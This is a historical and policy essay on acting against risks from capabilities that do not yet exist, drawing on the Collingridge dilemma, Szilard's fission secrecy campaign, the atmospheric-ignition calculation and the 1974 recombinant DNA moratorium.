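# Acting on Risks from Capabilities That Do Not Exist Yet

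## What does it mean to act before a capability exists?

Pre-emptive governance means putting rules, pauses or preparations in place before a harm has appeared, and usually before anyone can cause it. Since the 1930s scientists have called for it over nuclear weapons, genetically altered microbes, engineered influenza viruses, schemes for dimming sunlight and bacteria built from mirror-image molecules. Similar proposals now concern artificial intelligence. One early advocate was the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who believed that a nuclear chain reaction might one day power a bomb. In 1935 he wrote to F. A. Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, proposing that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He expected to persuade few of them, and he foresaw the main obstacle to acting early. As the historian Spencer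 Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard predicted that people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late" to do anything.

Britain's leading physicists thought it premature because they judged his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. Nobody discovered uranium fission until December 1938, and the first atomic bombs followed less than seven years later.

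Here, a capability is the practical ability to produce an effect, such as a chain reaction or an AI system that does AI research unaided. Knowing that the effect is possible in principle does not count. A pre-capability warning is a warning given before anyone can cause the danger, as Szilard's was. A precursor is a measurable result that tends to come before a dangerous capability and shows that it is nearer. One precursor of the atomic bomb was physicists' finding in March 1939 that a splitting uranium nucleus releases neutrons, which could split other nuclei.

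The nearest established term to pre-emptive governance is "anticipatory governance", which *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* defines as a broad capacity in society to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". According to the OECD's *Anticipatory governance of emerging technologies*, ministers from its mostly rich member countries welcomed a framework under that name in 2024. Anticipatory governance is broader than pre-emptive governance, which consists of particular measures against a particular danger. It also includes foresight exercises and public consultation on technologies that may do no harm.

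### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the standard account of why early control is hard in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, by the philosopher Marvin Croy (1996), explains that to avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know that it has or will have them and must still be able to change it. Collingridge claimed that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify intervening, as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

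Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could easily have changed its design and use, but they could not have foreseen smog or the harm from leaded petrol. Seventy years later the harms were well known, but the car had become very difficult to change. He used the term entrenchment for this process, in which people build other technologies around the first one, so that changing it means changing them too.

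He believed early prediction was bound to fail, so he advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to undo. In practice this favours small units over huge ones, low fixed costs, and keeping several technical options open. Croy objects that such flexibility costs money, and that without any forecast nobody can say how much to spend on it. A car maker in 1908 who could not foresee air pollution could not have estimated the cost of monitoring for it either. Croy concludes that prediction comes in degrees, and that with most technologies we are somewhere between ignorance and hindsight. That seems right, and every proposal to act early depends on at least a rough forecast.

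The record since 1980 is also better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that experience refutes the extreme version, in which control always comes too early or too late. New technologies often cause harm through a familiar mechanism, such as a known pollutant, so regulators need not wait to learn what the harm will be. The article treats dangers from scientific research separately, including recombinant DNA (DNA joined together from different organisms) and gain-of-function research (experiments that give a virus new abilities, such as spreading between mammals). Knowledge of these risks is very poor, but control is unusually good, because public funders pay for much of the work and the researchers belong to a small community and know one another. The article counts climate engineering and AI among the hard cases,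 as loosely defined technologies whose effects depend on how people use them. It also acknowledges that successful control in the research cases may be partly due to luck.

The problem Szilard faced differs somewhat from the one Collingridge described, though writers often confuse them. Collingridge's problem applies to technologies like the car, which existed in 1908 but whose harms were still obscure. In 1935, the harm an atomic bomb would do was obvious, but nobody knew whether one was possible. Most warnings about capabilities that don't exist yet are like Szilard's, so they need evidence about feasibility more than about side effects.

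Recent work on AI policy mostly applies Collingridge's version. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI governance, observes that the risks of AI systems are hard to forecast until companies deploy the systems at scale, by which time regulating them is difficult. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) adds the "pacing problem", which is that legal institutions cannot keep up with technical change. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) stresses that the dilemma arises from human decisions and institutions, which people can change. This work concerns systems that people already use or soon will, whereas a warning about an AI system that nobody has built is also subject to the uncertainty Szilard faced.

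### False alarms and missed alarms

Acting early risks responding to a danger that turns out not to be real (a false alarm), while waiting risks failing to act in time on one that is (a missed alarm). Choosing between weak evidence now and strong evidence later, sometimes called the evidence dilemma, means choosing which of these errors to risk. Szilard recalled that in 1939 he and Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, both wanted to be "conservative." Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

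Critics of precaution often say that false alarms are common. Hansen and Tickner tested this claim in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), a chapter for the European Environment Agency. They gathered 88 cases that someone had called needless regulation of health or environmental risks, and compared each with the later science. Four were false alarms, namely the American response to swine flu in 1976 and measures against saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. In about a third of the 88 cases the risk was real, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. The rest included scares that regulators never acted on and cases where action against one risk had created another.

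Hansen and Tickner conclude that "fear of false positives is misplaced", but their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. They counted a case as a false positive only if a government had regulated and later science gave at least "high confidence", 67 per cent or more, that the suspected risk was absent. Proof of harmlessness is rare in any field; they note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed just one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. The rule also excludes voluntary pauses, such as the one that molecular biologists adopted in 1974. They compare the four false positives they counted with missed alarms drawn largely from case studies of ignored warnings, so the two counts do not yield a rate for either error. The chapter does establish that many stock examples of needless alarm are bad examples.

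A warning can be sound even if it turns out to be a false alarm. In *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study of the recombinant DNA episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Katja Grace (2015) points out that scientists who urged caution did not necessarily think disaster was more likely than not. Suppose experts warn of twenty separate catastrophes and correctly give each a 5 per cent chance. On average, nineteen of the warnings will be false alarms, yet all twenty may have deserved a response. False alarms are also hard to identify, because when a precaution prevents harm, it can look from outside as if there was never any danger.

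### How far away was the capability?

"Before the capability exists" covers very different situations, which a rough four-point scale helps to separate. The history of the atomic bomb passes through all four points.

At the point of *idea only*, someone can describe the effect, but nobody has found a process that would produce it. Szilard's chain reaction was at this point in 1935. At *mechanism known*, experiments have established the underlying process. Fission had reached this point by March 1939, when groups in New York and Paris had detected the neutrons it releases. At *parts demonstrated*, separate components work, but nobody has put them together. In the spring of 1940, for instance, Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. At the last point, *whole assembled but harm unseen*, a warning still comes before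 the harm, but the capability already exists. The atomic bomb was at this point for three weeks in 1945, between its first test and its first use.

The cases that later sections examine fall at different points:

| Case | Main action | State of the capability at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | Szilard's proposals of 1934–35; secrecy among physicists, 1939–40 | Idea only at first; mechanism known by 1939, some parts demonstrated by 1940 |
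| Recombinant DNA | Moratorium of 1974; Asilomar conference of 1975 | Already feasible; harm unseen |
| Gain-of-function research | Pauses from 2012 onward | Already feasible, and laboratories had made the viruses; harm unseen |
| Solar geoengineering | Disputes over field trials and calls for non-use | Mechanism known from volcanic eruptions; no system able to cool the planet |
| Mirror life | Scientists' warning of 2024 | Parts demonstrated, such as mirror-image proteins; no mirror cell |

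Two of the best-known examples of scientific foresight were not pre-capability warnings when the main action came. Grace found that the safety categories agreed at Asilomar all seem to have applied to experiments researchers could already do. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, said attendees spent little time on dangers five or more years away because they were busy with what was already possible.

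Very early action looks rare. For its list *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for past efforts that resembled present work on AI risk. The features it looked for included a novel danger, little concern among eminent scientists, and a start at least fifteen years ahead. The list has four entries, all concerning nuclear weapons. Three are efforts by Szilard, and the other is a novel that H. G. Wells published in 1914. The group included only cases it happened to find, so the list cannot settle whether such efforts are rarely made or just rarely remembered.

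The scale measures what people know, and a position on it is hard to convert into years. People also don't always recognise a step along it. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards plutonium, a bomb material. Weart writes that they did so because they had not seen the connection with fission. Comparisons between technologies need similar care. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), who studied the making of the bomb for its lessons, treats that history as a source of hints about other technologies but not as a detailed guide to them.

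### How to judge a warning

Asking whether a warning was "right" runs several questions together. Grace's case study separates them, and the later sections put a version of her questions to every case:

1. Was the prediction right?
2. Was it reasonable, given what people knew at the time?
3. Did those who could act on the warning heed it?
4. Did the action lower the risk, or would it have done so if the danger had been real?
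5. What did it cost, side effects included?

People can predict a danger correctly but fail to act on it effectively, or the reverse. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's companion study of Szilard, credits him with correctly predicting that a chain reaction was possible and could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. Yet the secret patent he took out on the idea in 1934 neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention. Scientists everywhere respected the moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but the danger turned out to be close to non-existent.

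The second question is the hardest to answer fairly. Grace reports that scientists still disagree over whether their colleagues in 1975 should have known better, and she doubts that a modern consensus would settle it. Biologists have made many discoveries since then, but she sees little reason to think they have become better at reasoning under uncertainty.

The answer to the fourth question depends largely on the kind of harm, because a measure can work as intended and still be nearly worthless against the danger that prompted it. Grace imagines that organisms escape from a laboratory about once a month and that new precautions halve the chance. The precautions halve the problem if the organisms cause a brief stomach ache, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they only delay that by about a month.

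### Kinds of action

The responses people have tried or proposed differ in how much they restrict the work. The mildest is study, as when molecular biologists asked the US National Academy of Sciences in 1973 to set up a group to examine the risks of recombinant DNA. Monitoring goes a little further and involves checking precursors at regular intervals to notice when the capability is getting closer. Preparation means building defences in advance. In the 1970s, for example, biologists developed weakened bacteria that would be unlikely to survive if they escaped.

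Conditional rules let work continue until it reaches a stated point, when specified protections become mandatory. In AI, that point is usually a capability threshold, a level of ability that a company or regulator sets in advance. A pause, or moratorium, temporarily stops a defined class of work, with or without a date or condition for ending the pause. Szilard's secrecy proposal was a related restriction, but it applied to publication, not experiments. A ban forbids the work indefinitely.

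This order does not rank the kinds of action by how much harm they do. The American response to swine flu in 1976, a mass vaccination campaign, was preparation, but Hansen and Tickner record that it led to some deaths and drew resources away from other health risks. The kinds also overlap, since the 1974 moratorium served partly to allow time for study. A complete ban on research is weak by Collingridge's standard of easy correction, because it also stops the experiments that might show the ban to be a mistake. The recombinant DNA guidelines let most work continue under precautions, and the authorities loosened the guidelines as results came in.

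## Did early warnings about nuclear fission change anything?

Between 1933 and 1940, Leo Szilard tried to keep Germany from getting an atomic bomb by taking out a secret patent, urging physicists not to publish, and helping to warn President Roosevelt. The patent achieved almost nothing. The secrecy campaign failed in 1939 and succeeded in 1940, though recent work casts doubt on whether it held Germany back. The warning to Roosevelt made fear of a German bomb a reason for the United States to build one.

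### Counting neutrons

When a neutron, an uncharged particle from an atomic nucleus, strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus may split and release energy. One such fission releases far too little energy to be useful. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, writes that it must be scaled up by more than twenty powers of ten. A chain reaction can achieve this if each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split other nuclei.

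Suppose each fission releases ν neutrons on average, and a fraction p of them cause another fission. Each fission then causes an average of k = νp more, so a single fission leads to kⁿ fissions in the nth round. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. If k is 2, there are more than 10²⁰ fissions in the seventieth round.

Some neutrons always escape from the uranium, and some nuclei absorb neutrons without splitting, so not every neutron splits another nucleus. If each fission releases two neutrons, more than half must split another nucleus to keep the reaction going. If it releases 3.5, about 29 per cent is enough. That is why Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, call the release of neutrons "the key question once the reality of fission was assured". A release of one neutron or fewer per fission would have ruled out a bomb, though a higher number would not have proved that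 anyone could build one.

### The patent

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed talk of using atomic energy as "moonshine". The remark bothered Leo Szilard, a refugee in London who had read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs. According to *Leo Szilard* (Bernstein, 1987), the idea of a chain reaction came to him that month as he crossed Southampton Row. An element that gave out two neutrons for every one it absorbed could sustain such a reaction. Szilard also took Rutherford a different, plainly impractical scheme, and later told Edward Teller that he had been "thrown out of Rutherford's office".

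Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. His purpose is unclear. Badash and colleagues think he wanted to keep the idea from people who might make a weapon of it. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, thinks Szilard never expected a patent to stop the Germans (Grace, *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, 2014). In his view, Szilard hoped that a secret military patent, which would oblige British officials and technical staff to look at the idea, would lead them to pay for research, but they did not fund it.

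Wellerstein has some sympathy with those who doubted Szilard. Szilard's patent depended on a nuclear reaction that nobody knew to exist, and he had proposed the wrong materials for it. Physicists saw him, "perhaps accurately", as something of a crank. They had further reasons to refuse his 1935 proposal that they restrict their results to a few countries. According to Weart, they suspected that he wanted money because he sought patents, and they believed that secrecy would cut science off from the criticism it needs.

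On 21 December 1938 Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. That same month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin, and on 26 January 1939 Szilard sent a telegram cancelling his letter. Wellerstein thinks the years of brooding left Szilard better prepared than anyone to see what fission meant. This gave him a real head start in thinking about secrecy, but only a small one in seeing that a chain reaction was possible. Ord notes that Fermi, Frédéric Joliot in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California each saw the possibility within about a week of one another.

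### The pact that failed

Szilard lost part of that head start because he caught a cold. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalls going out in the rain when he heard about fission and then spending a week or more in bed. Meanwhile, Fermi discussed the possible release of neutrons at a private meeting in Washington. When Isidor Rabi, a colleague at Columbia, passed on Szilard's plea for secrecy, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Asked to explain, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

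On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs and that physicists should perhaps stop publishing on the subject. He asked for nothing definite, but said he would send a cable if the Americans agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own fission work but not secrecy. After weeks without a cable, Joliot and his collaborators, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

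By then Szilard had borrowed $2,000 to rent radium, and he and Walter Zinn had seen the neutrons for themselves in a single afternoon at Columbia. Fermi's group found them too. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and Teller argued for holding the papers back. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's wish. When they learned of the French publication, Fermi concluded there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department.

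While Pegram deliberated, Szilard and his friends tried to win everyone else over. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist who knew Halban well, cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. The plan used the journals as a control point, a place through which most of the work must pass and where someone can check or stop it. The editor of the *Physical Review* agreed to take part. Two leading British physicists supported the plan, and Szilard's group expected *Nature* to cooperate. A rival group in Washington promised to hold back its future papers. Niels Bohr, the most eminent physicist involved, doubted that the plan would work but went along with it.

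The French answered in early April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because an American news service had already reported neutrons seen in Washington. Szilard replied that these neutrons were a harmless by-product and that the Washington group had agreed to cooperate. In his final cable, Joliot said he favoured publishing at once.

Weart sets out several reasons that Joliot's team later recalled for not withholding their results. Joliot believed in an open international fellowship of scientists. If the French held back and others did not, they would lose the credit, and perhaps the money they needed to develop nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact whose only known sponsors were two refugees on the fringe of Columbia's physicists. Weart suggests that they might have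 found the proposal more plausible if it had come from Fermi or Bohr. They also doubted that manuscripts circulating in four countries would stay out of German and Soviet hands.

Pegram then released the Columbia papers as well. Szilard said that he had told a physicist in Illinois the results and sworn him to secrecy, but that Rabi found out the man knew and took this to mean that the secret was out.

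### What the French paper set off

On 22 April 1939 *Nature* published the French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true value is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it was. It persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real prospect. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and began experiments with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote independently to the War Office. A secret meeting on fission was held on 29 April, and the War Office set up a secret project immediately afterwards.

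The Soviet case is less certain. Weart says only that the news may have prompted Igor Kurchatov and others to write to the Soviet Academy of Sciences about uranium. MIRI's summary of Grace's study makes the stronger claim that Joliot's publication caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. Weart's claim is safer, because the research that began in 1939 was into whether nuclear energy was usable at all.

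The pact could not have kept the subject secret for long, since Hahn had already published the discovery of fission. But the neutron experiments needed ingenuity and a strong radioactive source, and only the groups in Paris and New York were then doing them. A delay of some months just before the war seems plausible, though nobody can say whether it would have mattered.

### Secrecy takes hold

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American physicists continued. Szilard asked the US government's new uranium committee to intervene and proposed extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications. In April 1940, an admiral attending one of the committee's meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

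At first they did so one paper at a time. In February Szilard had asked the *Physical Review* to hold back his detailed calculations for a nuclear reactor. Fermi and Anderson, studying carbon as a moderator, had found that it absorbs very few neutrons. When Szilard then suggested keeping the figure secret, Fermi "really lost his temper", but Pegram took Szilard's side and Fermi complied. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, now called plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, implying an official policy that did not exist, and Turner asked the journal to wait.

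Then in June the Berkeley paper appeared, revealing the first step of Turner's process. Other physicists protested, which helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who was already arranging a more systematic way to withhold papers. Breit had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences and used his seat on one of its bodies to write to journal editors. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of 1945, editors sent doubtful papers to Breit, he circulated them to a small committee of physicists, and the committee's verdict went back to the editors. The arrangement was entirely voluntary, and it worked. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

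Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier. By now the German army was overrunning France. Breit's plan also required less agreement than Szilard's, since only American journals had to take part, and an established member of the profession was running it.

The self-censorship campaign had a side effect that would have been hard to avoid. Ord reports that in 1940 Soviet scientists noticed that well-known physicists had stopped appearing in American journals, and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb. Wellerstein told Grace that the campaign was Szilard's most important contribution, because it gradually grew into the wartime system of military secrecy. The secrecy outlasted its purpose, although the people who built that system had expected most of it to end soon after the war.

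### Did secrecy mislead the German programme?

Weart argues that publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Later in 1940, he writes, German experiments wrongly indicated that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. The Germans turned instead to heavy water, a rare form of water that also slows neutrons, and never obtained enough of it. Ord also thinks the secrecy probably forced them to rely on heavy water. But he adds that Soviet scientists published accurate measurements for graphite, the form of carbon in question, and that the Germans seem not to have noticed.

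*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) presents a stronger challenge, recalculating the results in the wartime reports with modern data. The figures below are for pure carbon and measure, in millibarns, how readily a nucleus absorbs neutrons. One German physicist had calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8 millibarns.

| Source of the figure | Date | Absorption by carbon |
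|---|---|---|
| Werner Heisenberg's theoretical estimate | December 1939 | 3.0 |
| Anderson and Fermi, withheld from publication | April 1940 | 3.0 |
| Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen, Heidelberg | January 1941 | 7.5, give or take 1 |
| American repeat measurement | 1942 | 4.9 |
| Modern recalculation | 2020s | about 3.2 |

The famous secret was therefore a number that the leading German theorist had already proposed. Park and colleagues also think that Anderson and Fermi reached it largely through experimental error, since impurities in their commercial graphite should have raised the figure. Bothe's result was too high partly because he, like Fermi, used a wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons. Bothe also burned some graphite and measured the ash to find out how many neutrons the impurities absorbed. Much of the boron, a strong neutron absorber, escaped during the burning, so he attributed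 its absorption to the carbon. Fermi's group encountered the same puzzle within two weeks of Bothe, and Szilard guessed the cause.

Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen did too, and he reported the boron in April 1941. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, its experts knew that the sample had been impure. They still ruled out graphite because they thought it was practically impossible to make purer graphite. Germany was short of coke, the raw material for graphite, and needed what it had for steel. The Americans succeeded after finding an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania.

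Publishing Anderson and Fermi's measurement probably would not have given Germany a graphite reactor. It might have made Bothe suspect his sample sooner, but it would not have given him better material. The main German manufacturer had relied on petroleum coke imported from America, and those imports stopped in January 1940, three months before the measurement. Turner's paper may not have mattered much either, at least for Germany, because by July 1940 scientists there had worked out for themselves that plutonium might be usable in a bomb.

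According to MIRI's summary, Grace concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone. She adds that this may have made little difference, because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. This seems about right, since Szilard could not have known in 1940 that German industry lacked the coke, and withholding a few papers was a small sacrifice.

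### From warning to building

In July 1939 Szilard became convinced that a reactor of uranium and graphite would work. He first wanted to keep uranium from the Belgian Congo out of German hands. He and his fellow Hungarian Eugene Wigner drove to Long Island to find Albert Einstein, who knew the Belgian queen, and Einstein agreed to write to a Belgian minister. But Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to Roosevelt, advised them to approach the president. Einstein signed a letter to Roosevelt dated 2 August, and Sachs delivered it in October. The fear of a German bomb that had led Szilard to try to slow a rival down now led him to seek official backing to speed up research in America.

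Roosevelt appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which met on 21 October. Szilard had wanted the government's approval so that he could raise private funds, but when the discussion turned to money, he mentioned $2,000 for graphite. An army colonel lectured the visitors that morale, not weapons, wins wars. Wigner replied that in that case the army's budget might be cut, and the colonel promised the money.

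The warnings led to little action. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard says that nobody in the United States ran an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940. In June 1940, Lyman Briggs, who chaired the government's uranium committee, dissolved a group of technical advisers as soon as it met because he feared that Congress would object to spending money on the advice of recent immigrants. Smyth records that by November 1941 the government had approved uranium projects worth a total of about $300,000, while one wartime laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million.

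Wellerstein told Grace that if nobody had sent the letter, the bomb would probably have arrived at about the same time. Another part of the government would have set up a similar committee, and the decisive push came from Britain. In 1941 a British committee concluded that the United States could build a bomb without great difficulty. Briggs received its report but kept it to himself. The physicist Mark Oliphant came from Britain to find out what had happened to the report and argued its case to senior Americans. Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, then took control of the work and expanded it.

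Smyth gives American scientists more of the credit, since a National Academy committee reached a favourable conclusion without seeing the British review. The letter plays little part in the 1941 decision in either account. Wellerstein concedes that his view is speculative, and that the early committee may have kept some physicists from drifting into other war work. The French paper drew George Thomson into the subject in 1939, and he later formally handed over the British report. That paper, the publication Szilard tried hardest to stop, may therefore have contributed more to the American bomb than the letter he arranged.

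By the time the United States committed heavily to building an atomic bomb, Germany was barely competing in the race that had justified the effort. After a review in February 1942, the German army handed its uranium work to a civilian ministry because it judged that the work would not help decide the war. Ord dates the major American commitment to September 1942. Over the next three years, the United States spent more than a hundred times as much on the project as it had in the previous three.

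Ord still thinks the fear was reasonable. Germany had started early and had the industrial means, since it spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb. But Britain and America based an enormous effort on this fear and did little spying on the German project until late in the war, which Ord finds puzzling. Einstein said in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing."

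### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942 the bomb's designers raised their own warning. Teller, who worked in Oppenheimer's group, realised that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything before it on Earth. He asked whether the heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air, or hydrogen nuclei in the sea, react with one another and release enough energy to spread the reaction around the globe. Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk. In an interview for Web of Stories, Teller remembered that Compton used the problem as one of the main arguments for giving the group a separate laboratory.

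Hot air gains energy from nuclear reactions and loses it as radiation, and the reactions die out if the air always loses energy faster than it gains it. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin calculated both rates at different temperatures, deliberately assuming that nitrogen reacts far more readily than seemed likely. They called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor, and any value above 1 means that the reactions die out.

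They concluded in their written report, quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, that energy losses always exceeded gains. The "only disquieting feature" was that the safety factor fell quickly as the temperature rose, to about 1.6. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the rest of the argument. Reaching such temperatures would take bombs far larger than any then under consideration, and even then the hot air would also lose energy as its electrons transferred it to light.

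The margin of 1.6 is safer than it sounds because the assumptions behind it were already tilted towards disaster. Hans Bethe, another member of the group, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's first calculation and, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, "didn't believe it from the first minute". In an essay that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* put online in 2020, Bethe argues that nuclear reactions in the air around a bomb would be rarer than those inside a star, and that even in the sun, hydrogen and carbon react so slowly that the carbon would last several million years.

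The report was more guarded. Its closing lines, which Wellerstein quotes on his blog Restricted Data, mention "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" and call further work highly desirable. Wellerstein finds this less reassuring than one might like, because some of the same scientists were working on weapons thousands of times more powerful.

The writer Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton, reported in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reports her account differently, saying that Compton approved the test after putting the odds at slightly less than one in three million. The two figures differ by a factor of nine. When the physicist H. C. Dudley revived the story in 1975, Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood"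 Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere.

The surviving calculation supports Bethe insofar as it yields a ratio of energies, not a probability. A figure like Buck's would make sense only as an estimate of the chance that the physicists had made a mistake, and the report contains no sign that they made such an estimate. They settled the question among themselves before the first test in July 1945 and wrote up the full argument in 1946, but the government kept it classified until 1973.

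## Did the pause on recombinant DNA work?

Thirty years after physicists privately calculated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, molecular biologists warned in leading journals that their own experiments might spread disease, and asked colleagues everywhere to stop some of the work. As far as anyone knows, everyone complied. The pause lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety rules. It succeeded as a pause, where Szilard's attempt in 1939 had failed, but nobody can say whether it prevented any harm, because the organisms that worried people turned out to be nearly harmless.

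### Joining DNA from different species

Bacteria protect themselves with restriction enzymes, which cut up foreign DNA at particular sequences. Some of these enzymes leave short single-stranded tails, known as sticky ends, that pair with other tails made by the same enzyme. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes how biologists use these tails to join pieces of DNA. They cut open a vector, usually a virus or a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that a bacterium carries outside its chromosome), and let a piece of foreign DNA stick to it. Another enzyme seals the joints. The biologists then put the combined molecule into a host cell, where it multiplies.

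The host was usually *Escherichia coli*, or *E. coli*, because biologists knew it well. Strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and trade genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. The standard laboratory strain, K12, seldom settles in the gut, but it survives passage through it, so it could in principle transfer a plasmid to the bacteria that live there.

The best-known fear was that *E. coli* carrying genes from a tumour virus would spread cancer. Grace, drawing on Sheldon Krimsky's history of the controversy, records several others, including that bacteria might acquire the gene for botulinum toxin or become resistant to antibiotics. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss worried that gut bacteria able to digest cellulose would deprive people of dietary fibre and give them bowel disease. To cause a disaster, the altered bacteria had to escape, survive among wild competitors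 and do damage, and in 1974 nobody had good estimates of how likely each step was.

### From one experiment to a public letter

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to use SV40, a monkey virus that can make human cells in a dish cancerous, to carry genes into animal cells. He suggested that Janet Mertz, a graduate student, test whether *E. coli* would take up the virus's genes. In the summer of 1971 Mertz described the plan during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher there, was appalled and telephoned Berg. Berg was indignant, but he asked other scientists what they thought. He called the experiment off in early 1972, according to Peterson's *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (2010). *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a summer school in Sicily, also in 1971, where Berg lectured on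 his work and about eighty people discussed the hazards over beer until midnight.

Berg's group built the hybrid molecule in 1972 but never put it into bacteria. Their method took many enzymes and considerable skill, which limited who could copy it. But in 1973, Cohen recounts in *The Manipulation of Genes*, he and Annie Chang at Stanford, with Herbert Boyer and Robert Helling in San Francisco, used only one cutting enzyme to splice pieces of two plasmids together, then inserted the result into *E. coli*. Berg said the new technique "made it possible for anybody to do anything" (quoted in Distillations' *An Absolute Good?*, 2025).

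Boyer described the method in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids. The next morning those present voted overwhelmingly to send a letter alerting the National Academy of Sciences, and by a smaller majority to publish it. Singer and Soll (1973), the co-chairs, warned the Academy's president of "new kinds of viruses with biological activity of unpredictable nature" and asked for a study committee. The Academy gave the job to Berg. By then other laboratories were asking him for materials, and when he questioned the callers, he found that many had not thought about safety. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reports that some scientists requesting plasmids planned the same tumour-virus experiment he had given up.

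### What the moratorium covered

Berg's committee met in April 1974 and published its letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), in July. The committee asked scientists throughout the world to voluntarily put off two types of experiment. Type 1 was making plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. Type 2 was joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The committee said only that scientists should not "lightly" link ordinary animal DNA to plasmids, so most recombinant DNA work could continue.

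The pause was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The committee acknowledged that its concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". It also called for an international meeting early the next year and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to consider setting up an advisory committee.

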